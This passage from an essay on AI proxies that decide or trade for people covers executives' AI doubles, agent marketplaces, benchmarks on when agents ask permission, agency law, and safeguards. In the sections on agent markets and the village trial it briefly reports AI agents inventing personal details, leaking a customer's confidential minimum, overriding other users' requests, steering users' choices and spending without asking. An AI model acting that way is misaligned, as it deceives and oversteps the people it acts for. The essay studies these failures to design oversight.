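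People may also care about how others decide for them. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, bases an objection to predictors on such preferences. A patient might want an operation but also want her sister, not a computer program, to decide. A model that was always right would predict this too, and doctors who followed that prediction would have to ask the sister instead of using the model.

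### Why impersonal decisions feel uncomfortable

Many people dislike leaving important decisions to a procedure, even one they trust. Bloom and Paul try to explain why in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, a philosophical chapter that reports no experiment of its own. The chapter opens with a joke about a behavioural economist who is agonising over a job offer. When a friend suggests that she list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up, as she teaches, she is furious because this decision is serious.

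Bloom and Paul point out that people are happy to use lists, ratings and statistics when making big decisions, as long as they make the final choice themselves. They cite Keren and Teigen, who found that people were uncomfortable tossing a coin to decide whose life to save, but not tossing one to choose between the opera and the theatre.

The chapter considers two explanations. One is that people want autonomy, meaning they want to make the choice themselves, on whatever grounds they like. The other is that they want authenticity, which requires them to imagine what each option would be like and choose the one that is true to themselves. If the economist lets an AI system pick a job and turn down the other one for her, she has neither autonomy nor authenticity. If the system scores each job and she does the final sum and chooses, she has autonomy but not authenticity.

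The two authors disagree about whether the second arrangement would satisfy people. Paul Bloom thinks it would, as long as people trusted the data. L. A. Paul thinks scores can't capture what matters about a new life, particularly if living it would change what the person values. They agree that only research can show what people want, and they mention a study by Oktar and Lombrozo. According to its title, people favour intuition over deliberation when authenticity matters. If that is right, people may care less about weighing reasons than about feeling that the choice came from them.

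People's discomfort with delegating a choice is weak evidence that delegating is a mistake. Bloom and Paul imagine a website that chooses books for you better than you can. If all you want is to enjoy your reading, you should let it choose, even if you would like to choose for yourself. But making a choice can affect how much people like the result. The chapter cites experiments in which people chose between two things they valued about equally, and later liked the chosen one more, even when they hadn't known what they were choosing. So if a proxy correctly picks the job someone would have picked, they might still like it less than if they had chosen it themselves.

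Paul's argument is mainly about choices that shape the chooser's own life. It has little bearing on most of the officer's work, because the applicants, not the officer, live with the results.

### Who can answer for the decision

Suppose the model predicts the officer's next choice perfectly, including mistakes. On the Friday when the officer would have misread the workshop's budget, the model predicts a refusal. The foundation sends the refusal letter without showing the officer the file. The workshop's founder writes back to point out that the budget covered two years.

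If the officer had made the decision, they could tell the founder "I misread your budget, and I'm sorry", and reverse it. But here the model decided, so no person misread the budget. The officer can truthfully say "I would have made the same mistake", but that doesn't justify the refusal. They can apologise for letting the model decide, or for not checking its output, but those are different faults. The model could also send the founder the exact apology the officer would have written, but if the officer hasn't heard about the mistake, they aren't sorry for it, and the letter is misleading.

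Moran connects making up one's mind with taking responsibility for the result. When the officer decides by weighing reasons, the founder can ask for those reasons and challenge them, and the officer can change the decision if they turn out to be bad. A model can produce reasons too, and a perfect one might list exactly those the officer would have given. But until someone reads and accepts them, they are only a prediction of what the officer would say. Once the officer accepts them, the founder can argue with the officer about them.

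Earp and colleagues want hospital rules to keep relatives and doctors responsible for treatment decisions even when they use a predictor. This seems right. If S's family stops her tube feeding because a model correctly predicts that she would refuse it, the family has made the decision, and nobody should avoid responsibility for it by calling it hers.

The need for someone to answer for a decision is greatest when it affects other people. Someone who lives alone may never need an explanation of why an app chose a film for them, but a rejected applicant needs one even if the stakes are small.

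### What consent can add

People often leave decisions to others and remain responsible for them. If a man asks his wife to handle their invitations and she accepts one for both of them, he has accepted it. Someone whose agent buys a house for them at an agreed price has bought a house. Bloom and Paul mention people who let a partner or even a waiter choose their meal. Decisions made out of habit are also a person's own. An officer who has halved grants for years may hardly think about the next one, but still decides it. If every decision required fresh thought, much of what people do would not count as their own.

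These examples show that a person doesn't have to deliberate each time, but not that a correct prediction is enough. Suppose the wife accepts an invitation that her husband would have refused. His hosts can still expect him, and he owes them an apology if he doesn't come. Now suppose a neighbour, whom nobody asked, accepts an invitation that the husband would have accepted. The neighbour predicted correctly, but the husband hasn't accepted the invitation. The difference is that he authorised his wife. Her ability to predict what he wants was a good reason to authorise her, but it didn't give her the authority. The law has its own rules about when one person can act for another.

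The comparison with habits also has limits, because the officer can notice something odd about a file and drop the habit halfway through. A model trained on the habit may be unable to do this, and if nobody is watching, it will keep halving grants after the officer would have had doubts. A perfect model would stop when the officer would have, but the officer would still need to know it had stopped in order to explain the new policy to applicants.

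A person can often make a model's predictions their own decisions by consenting in advance. Suppose the officer tests the model, tells the foundation to use it for requests under 5,000 euros, and agrees to answer for the results, including the model's mistakes. Those grants are then the officer's decisions in much the same way as the dinner invitation was the husband's. This works best for large numbers of similar requests that the officer can foresee, and less well for an unprecedented one, because the officer may not have had anything like it in mind when agreeing.

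Earp and colleagues report a similar idea from Ballantyne and Style for medical care. While a patient is still well, a predictor could draft their advance directive, which the patient would then correct and approve. The patient's approval would turn the predictions into instructions. But as the experiment on default options suggests, some patients might approve whatever the draft contained. They could reduce this risk by answering the most important questions before seeing the predictor's answers.

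Approval afterwards can help too, although it comes too late for a patient who has died. If the officer reads on Monday what the model paid out on Friday, and agrees with it, the applicants have someone who will stand behind the decision. This is most valuable if the officer could still have cancelled the payment. The officer also needs time to read the files. An officer who approves 300 payments in ten minutes has accepted responsibility for them but can't explain much about why they were made.

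## Personal proxies in use

Executives, advisers and volunteers in experiments already let models speak or trade for them, usually under looser restrictions than the officer's 5,000-euro limit. Most accounts of these proxies come from the people who built or use them.

### Executives' AI doubles

The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin issuer Circle, gave a language model his podcast interviews, public writing and a collection of internal communications so that it could help him write drafts. The results impressed him, and he opened the AI double to his more than 1,000 employees, who can try out an idea on it before bringing it to him.

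As Allaire describes it, the double prepares people for a conversation with him, so he still makes the decisions. But if the double criticises an idea that Allaire would have liked, an employee may drop it and Allaire will never hear it. He bases his view that the double thinks as he does on his own impression, not on a comparison of its answers with his.

Strangers are the main users of other doubles. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, refers some of the people who want his advice to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. When the journalist Sarah Kessler told it that she planned to sell peanut brittle to children, it replied that her real customers were their parents. That is sensible advice, but only Rachitsky could say whether he would have given it. He has since become an adviser to Delphi, the company whose software he used to make the bot, so his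 praise of Lennybot isn't independent evidence. Many users would otherwise get no advice from him and may be happy with a good answer that he wouldn't have given, whereas Allaire's employees need to know what Allaire thinks.

Brunet proposes a way to replace such impressions with a number. A judge tries to tell the person's answers from the copy's, and the copy's score depends on how often the judge is right:

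score = 1 − |2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1|

If Allaire's employees guessed correctly 70 per cent of the time, the double would score 0.6. The score also depends on who is judging, since a close colleague may notice things a stranger would miss, especially over several months. As with the Dennett model, passing for the person doesn't show that the double would agree with them.

Some people don't want to deal with a copy, however good it is. Lou Shipley teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School and has limited office hours, so he offered them meetings with his double. "They actually want to meet me," he told Kessler. Adam Dorrell, who runs a software company, had a similar experience with a double trained on about two million words of his content, although he found it impressive. Mattes (2026), in *Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself*, reports that the marketing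 chief of Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, made a replica of himself so that employees could vent about budget cuts. People who complain about a budget usually want to be heard by someone who can change it, and a better copy of their boss wouldn't give them that.

People also use doubles in meetings, sometimes only to deliver a message. The marketing chief of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, couldn't attend a board meeting, so he presented through a video of his avatar. A video like this has to look and sound like him but doesn't require a model of his judgment.

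### Agents that buy and sell

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend and could close deals without asking the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

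Nobody could overrule an agent during the trading, so employees could only express disagreement afterwards. They rated the fairness of the deals at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46 per cent said they would pay for such an agent. These were volunteers from the company that makes the model, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. A price can also be fair to both sides even if the buyer would never have chosen to make the purchase.

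One agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modeled his preferences so accurately. The snowboard suited his taste, but the model was wrong about what he would choose next, because he had no use for a second one. Another agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. The agent had invented this detail, but both employees were happy to keep the appointment.

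Anthropic also ran three practice markets alongside the real one. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, large differences given the median price of $12. But employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 put Opus higher and 11 put Haiku higher, which could easily be chance. Employees may have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. Even so, an owner's satisfaction doesn't show that the agent did well.

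Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) compares agents with their owners more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The employees and their agents also ranked the same ten books. The agents put 61 per cent of the pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a random ranking. This is a real gain from a five-minute chat, but an agent could still easily choose the wrong book. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly.

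An agent can also get a deal by revealing information its owner would have kept private. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 openly available models as negotiators for simulated customers. In one case, a customer wanted a refund from her internet provider and would accept no less than $145. Her agent asked for $165 but revealed her minimum in the same message, and the provider paid exactly $145. A real customer who saw only the refund might have been pleased with it.

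The benchmark therefore reports how often each model reached a deal and how often it did so while keeping its duties to the customer, such as confidentiality. The best model scored 82 per cent on the first measure and 75 per cent on the second. Another scored 44 and 6 per cent. These were fairly small models, so the figures don't show how often the strongest ones make such mistakes.

### A village of agents

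In 2026, Edge Esmeralda, a four-week temporary village in California, offered every attendee a personal agent. The agents could look for people their owners might want to meet. Edge City, one of the organisers, says the agents asked before sharing anyone's profile. In *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, Kosters, Law and Vendrov (2026) report that the system found 9,688 possible connections and proposed 572 introductions, of which 147 led to a conversation.

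字母榜's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial, reports that 239 residents had agents and that an introduction went ahead only if both people accepted it. About 26 per cent of the proposals succeeded. If the two people in each pair decided independently and were equally likely to accept, residents seem to have declined or ignored roughly half of the suggestions they received, since 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26. Some were probably just busy, so this doesn't cleanly measure how often the agents misjudged them. But residents could easily correct a poor suggestion by not replying.

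Other mistakes were harder to catch. Kosters and colleagues report that agents made up personal details, and 字母榜 adds that one resident found invented information in the profile their agent had written. Residents who didn't read their profiles would have missed such errors.

The agents also funded proposals, including a trauma-imaging study and a deliberately strange bucket hat. Allocating money this way comes close to voting on their owners' behalf, but a list of funded projects doesn't show whether the residents would have made the same choices. The organisers could have checked by asking some residents to allocate the money themselves before seeing what their agents had done. The organisers would also have needed to know whom each agent represented. Two apparently separate agents posted in the same discussion on the village's online forum from a single account, which in a vote could give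 one person two votes.

*My Digital Twin Walks the City* (2026) compares people's choices, and their reasons for them, with those of their agents. Thirty people and their personalised agents separately chose routes using the same street photographs and marked their reasons for each choice. The paper calls the result "competency-without-comprehension", meaning that an agent can choose as its owner does without representing how the owner reasons. This is a problem if city planners consult agents instead of residents. Suppose a resident avoids a street because it is badly lit, and the agent avoids it because it has no trees. They agree on the route, but a planner who relied on the agent would plant trees instead of improving the lighting.

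Even if each agent knows exactly what its owner wants, the agents may together serve their owners badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users who shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

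### What people will hand over

People may prefer to make a decision themselves even when handing it over would earn them more. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played negotiation games with help from an AI adviser, an AI coach or an AI delegate that acted on its own. They strongly preferred the adviser, although groups made the largest total gains with the delegate. With an adviser or a coach, people often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions to fit cautious social norms.

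The paper treats these changes as lost value because it measures success by the group's gains. But a player who deliberately made a more modest offer may have got what they wanted. The changes are evidence that the players disagreed with the AI, and they are mistakes only if the players cared about nothing but gains. The delegates didn't exploit people who had no AI help, whose gains rose by 21.6 per cent because the delegates made better offers available to everyone.

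People can have the final say without using their own judgment. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86 per cent of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about half the time at most. An owner who rarely overrules a proxy may therefore be following it, even if it is a poor match for what they would have decided alone.

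### Advice from a future self

Some chatbots speak as an older version of the user and appear with an artificially aged face. In *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, Gupta (2026) writes that talking to one can guide people stuck on a difficult decision, and that the open question is what information to give the bot.

That question is hardest for choices that change what a person values, such as adopting a child. The bot will probably speak as a contented parent if its instructions say that the user adopted, but it may speak just as warmly about a life without children if they say that the user didn't. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore determine the advice in advance, much as whoever chooses the weights can in Pettigrew's proposal. The bot also bases its older version of the user on what the user says today, and people tend to underestimate how much they will change.

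Someone who feels more certain after such a conversation might have made the same choice without it. To find out whether the bots change later choices, researchers would have to give the conversation to a random half of a group and follow everyone long enough to see what they did. They could also vary the bot's instructions. If users whose bot described a happy life as a parent adopted more often than users whose bot described a happy life without children, the instructions would have influenced a decision that was supposed to be the user's own.

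### Disagreement that nobody sees

Stories about successful proxies are weak evidence of how often a proxy gets its owner wrong, because people usually report only the mistakes they notice. Suppose an executive's double answers 1,000 questions, and the executive would reject 100 of the answers. Employees bring the executive the 50 answers that look odd to them, and 20 of these turn out to be wrong. The other 80 wrong answers seem plausible, so employees act on them. The executive may conclude from the 20 known mistakes that the double is wrong 2 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

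The company would get a better estimate by picking 50 of the 1,000 questions at random, which would turn up about five disagreements on average. The executive should answer the 50 questions before seeing the double's answers. Otherwise, like the analysts, they might accept an answer they would never have given.

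## Terms on which a proxy can decide

An executive who learns that their double is wrong 10 per cent of the time still has to decide which questions it may answer. The simplest rule weighs the harm from a wrong answer against the trouble of asking. Let p be the chance that the proxy matches the person, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the cost of asking. The proxy should defer, returning the decision to the person, when:

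(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the foundation officer's model matches the officer 90 per cent of the time, and interrupting the officer counts as a loss of 2 units. If a mistake on a small grant would be a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from not asking the officer is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the decision should be left to the model. If a mistake on a larger grant would be a loss of 50, the expected loss is 5, so the officer should be consulted.

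The model should decide only if p is at least 1 − c/L, which is 0.80 for the small grant and 0.96 for the larger one. *GLiDE* (2026) traces such confidence thresholds to work by Chow in 1970. With a higher threshold, the model usually decides fewer cases and gets fewer of those wrong.

No single threshold suits every decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was as likely to decline a question as to answer it when its confidence was about 77 per cent. By the rule above, that threshold is right only if a mistake is a little over four times as bad as asking.

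The rule also assumes that asking produces the right answer. If the aim is to follow the officer's settled way of deciding, and the officer departs from it one time in ten, asking is no more accurate than using a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. There may still be good reason to ask, because the officer can then answer for the decision. The rule leaves this out, so it never recommends asking when p is 1.

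### Where the calculation goes wrong

The foundation has to estimate p from past decisions, so the estimate is least reliable for unfamiliar cases. On the new questions in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, for example, twins built from a long personal record were no more accurate than twins built from a few demographic facts. The model's confidence may not drop at all in a broken-leg case, such as the sale of the workshop's building, because the sale isn't in the file.

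Models also fill gaps without flagging them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the stated preferences don't settle a question, models tend to make predictable assumptions instead of declining to answer. Some complete a partial ranking alphabetically. A model told only that the officer ranks the workshop first might put the choir ahead of the library because C comes before L. Offering the models an "uncertain" option solved the problem only in some settings.

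An average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will make about 40 mistakes in 400 decisions. Suppose all 40 concern new groups without audited accounts. The table compares the total cost of three policies when asking again costs 2 units.

| Policy | Each mistake costs 10 | Each mistake costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides all 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
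| The officer decides all 400 | 800 | 800 |
| The officer decides only the 40 | 80 | 80 |

With p at 0.9 for every application, the rule gives the first policy when mistakes are less serious and the second when they are more serious. Both policies are much worse than asking about the right 40. Mistakes often cluster. In the study of digital twins, the twins' average answer differed measurably from people's on 105 of 164 outcomes, which wouldn't happen if the twins' errors were random and cancelled out.

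Some losses are also hard to put a number on. The rule treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 units like a certain loss of 5, which makes sense for a foundation that makes hundreds of small grants. It makes less sense for a workshop that will close if the foundation refuses it, or for a patient who will die if the doctors stop treatment. The foundation also chooses L, although the applicants bear most of the loss, so it may set L too low.

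### Systems that learn when to ask

Computer scientists have built systems that learn which cases to hand to a human expert, a method called learning to defer. One part of the system produces an answer, and another decides whether to use it or hand over the case. Researchers train both parts on cases for which they have the expert's answer and the correct one. Ideally, the system hands over a case whenever the expert is more likely than the system to be right.

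Most of these systems assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore built a system that learns how the expert's accuracy changes over a session and takes into account whether the expert's recent answers were right.

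The new system did better than ordinary learning to defer on all three tasks Mou and colleagues tested. It raised accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent at classifying photographs with an expert whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through a session, and from 90.7 to about 92 per cent at detecting hate speech with a steadily declining expert. On chest X-rays, it raised the score from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The experts in these tests were simulated. With real answers from three people who had classified photographs, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest could have been due to chance.

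These tasks have right answers that don't depend on the expert, so it makes sense to take cases away from a tired radiologist. Having the officer's model take over on Fridays would assume that the officer's harsher Friday decisions are mistakes. Mou and colleagues point out that the system gets the expert's results only on the cases it hands over, so a system that rarely hands any over can't detect that the expert has recovered. Similarly, a model that never refers cases to the officer can't detect that the officer has dropped the audit habit. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over a case to check.

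Learning to defer usually requires many answers from each expert. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, reduced that number by up to 91 per cent with a method that produces a set of plausible answers, then picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. They tested it on images, but the officer's model could use the same idea, deciding alone when only a half grant is plausible and asking when a full grant is plausible too.

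AI agents that act for people don't always ask when they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. But when the models carried out tasks with simulated tools, every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

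In another test, three of the models were given explicit written rules about when to ask, and followed them 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The foundation should therefore give its model an instruction like "ask before refusing any group less than a year old", not "ask if you are unsure". *AcCoRD* (2026) uses a prompt that makes an agent check before every step whether it is unsure about a relevant preference, state the answer, and ask the user if it is unsure. This could help, but it still relies on the model recognising its own uncertainty.

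### What the law requires of human agents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, calls a person who acts on behalf of another the agent and the person they act for the principal. An agent has authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to take it. A correct guess isn't enough unless it is based on something the principal has expressed. The agent also has to stay within that authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions.

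With a few exceptions, the principal can withdraw the authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. The authority also ends once the agent knows that the principal has died or permanently lost the capacity to decide. And it ends if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree, which covers many broken-leg cases.

A durable power of attorney lets an agent keep acting for the person who appointed them, the principal, after the principal loses capacity, which is often when an agent is most needed. Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law for American states that covers property but not health care, a power is durable unless it says otherwise. The agent needs explicit permission for acts that could use up the principal's property or change who inherits it. A spouse's authority as agent normally ends when divorce proceedings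 begin. Whitton (2013), the Act's reporter, lists a mandatory duty to follow the principal's reasonable expectations if the agent knows them. This duty is close to substituted judgment, but it applies to an agent the principal has chosen.

A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which the American Law Institute calls ratification. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had acted with authority. But people can ratify an act only if whoever did it was acting, or claimed to be acting, as their agent. If the neighbour who accepted the husband's invitation had claimed to speak for him, the husband could have adopted the acceptance as his own.

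Some decisions are too personal for anyone else to make. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not permit anyone to consent to marriage, sexual relations or adoption for a person who lacks capacity. Nor does it let anyone vote on the person's behalf, even someone who knows exactly how they would have voted.

A model can't hold authority as a human agent can, because legal agency requires two persons. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the general view is that an AI system is an instrument and that whoever deploys it is responsible for what it does. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, recommend treating agency law as a list of goals and harms for designers to consider, not as rules for software to follow. They worry that companies will otherwise blame their software, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was a separate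 legal entity.

Limits on a human agent's authority also work well for a model. A payment system can block any grant above 5,000 euros whatever the model recommends, which is more reliable than telling a human agent not to exceed the limit. Ending a model's authority is harder. If the officer had a stroke, a human agent would probably hear about it, but a model would keep making decisions until someone switched off the model and any copies.

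The duty to interpret instructions sensibly is harder to apply to AI systems. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) explains that human agents must sometimes ask the principal what an instruction means, although every question reduces the benefit of having an agent. They must also tell the principal important facts that they know or should know, but it is often unclear what an AI system knows.

Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. Desai and Riedl imagine an AI agent that buys a record player for $350 when the user's limit is $450. Another shop sells the same model for $300, but the agent's maker earns a commission from the first shop. The user may be delighted, and the agent would pass a test of whether it matches the user's taste in record players. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law can't yet adequately deal with such hidden interests.

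### Which of a person's aims the agent serves

An agent loyal to one person can still have to choose between that person's aims. *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?* (Schrage, 2026) describes a chief financial officer who clears 17 of an agent's recommendations after midnight, before an earnings call. The executive wanted careful decisions when setting the company's priorities, but is now exhausted and wants to empty the queue. Schrage draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. An agent that follows only the latest instruction sides with whichever self gave it.

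Schrage's remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions that the person writes after reflection and away from immediate temptation. Suppose the executive's charter tells the agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5 per cent. At 11 p.m., the executive tells it to push one through anyway. Before obeying or refusing, the agent records the conflict and asks whether an assumption, a measure of success, a constraint or a trade-off has changed.

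This is a sensible way to treat the late-night instruction, because the executive may be tired or may have just learned that the only other supplier has gone bankrupt. The question lets them say which. But experiments on choice blindness suggest that a tired executive could give a fluent reason for a decision they hadn't thought about, so someone should check the reason when the stakes are high.

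The charter also favours aims that people form calmly and in advance. Schrage says it puts no self above the others and only favours certain procedures, but in practice those procedures give planning an advantage over spontaneity, and Joe in the cafeteria might reasonably object. Agency law generally favours the latest lawful instruction instead. A charter can be compatible with this if it only delays the executive's instruction and leaves them free to insist. If it could block the instruction permanently, the executive would be like the Russian nobleman who tried to bind his later self.

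Schrage also proposes "reflective escrow", in which the agent finishes an important task but withholds the result until the person revises the request in a way that shows they now understand the task differently. This would prevent thoughtless approval, but someone who got the request right the first time would have to invent a change. The charter's question is better, because the person can answer that nothing has changed.

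The proposed records of how often people revise an agent's suggestions are also ambiguous. An executive who changes one recommendation in 17 accepts 94 per cent of them, which could mean that the agent is good or that the executive has stopped reading. Schrage acknowledges that many people won't want this kind of measurement, and that constant deliberation could crowd out the spontaneity that makes much of life worthwhile. The paper reports no trial of the charter or the escrow, so it doesn't show whether either improves decisions.

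### What each safeguard can catch

A limited remit keeps the model away from unfamiliar applications and large losses. It also fits what people say they want. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* were willing to let AI do much of a task if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Pochampally's results are good evidence that models can follow clear limits, at least in simple tests, but not that people set the right limits. For example, a ceiling of 5,000 euros per grant doesn't stop a model from making 200 bad grants of 4,900 euros, so the foundation also needs a limit on the total.

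Putting an expiry date on the record addresses changes in the officer. The studies of treatment preferences don't support any particular date. Whether the foundation freezes the model or updates it, the main benefit of a date may be that the model's authority lapses unless the officer decides to renew it. The foundation should also suspend the model early after an event such as a serious illness or a new grants policy.

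Comparing a random sample of the model's decisions with fresh decisions by the officer can reveal unnoticed mistakes, but small samples can mislead. If the model is wrong 6 per cent of the time, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 50 random checks will find no mistakes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how to allow for this when choosing a confidence threshold, by calculating how high the true error rate could be given the sample size.

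A random sample can also miss a whole kind of case. If 8 of the 400 applications come from refugee groups, a sample of 50 will include none of them about a third of the time. The foundation should sample some applications of every important kind. It should also expect some disagreements that don't come from errors in the model. If the officer departs from their usual answer one time in ten, even a model that always gives the usual answer will differ from about five of the 50 decisions. To help identify these disagreements, the officer could decide the disputed applications again a few weeks later, still without seeing the model's recommendations.

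Stated reasons help people such as the workshop's founder challenge a decision. But Desai and Riedl warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that people may trust the model more just because it gave an explanation. There is no good evidence here that reading a model's reasons helps people detect when it has departed from their own judgment. The reasons are most useful when they contain claims that someone can check against the file.

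Desai and Riedl also suggest giving the explanation before any action that can't be undone. In their example, a user tells an agent to get an urgent document to an office by the next morning, and the agent spends $150 on delivery. If it had first explained that it was choosing the most expensive service because the user stressed urgency and set no price limit, the user could have set one. Explaining first seems likely to help, but they say researchers are still working out when explanations are most useful.

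The power to reverse a decision reduces the loss from a mistake, but only if someone notices in time. Let r be the share of mistakes that people catch in time, and k the cost of correcting one. The model should then ask first when:

(1 − p) × [(1 − r) × L + r × k] > c

For the larger grant, p is again 0.9, L is 50 and c is 2. If a corrected mistake causes a loss of 3 and people catch 80 per cent of mistakes, the expected loss is 0.1 × (10 + 2.4) = 1.24. This is less than c, so the model can decide. If people catch only 20 per cent, the expected loss is 0.1 × (40 + 0.6) = 4.06, which is more than c, so the model should ask.

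Some mistakes are easier to catch than others. Desai and Riedl mention a journalist whose AI agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking. A notification from the card company gave the journalist a chance to cancel the order. A group that the foundation wrongly refuses gets no such warning. If a model misread its budget, the group may assume that the officer preferred someone else. The foundation could hold both refusals and payments for a week and have the officer read a sample of each before the letters go out.
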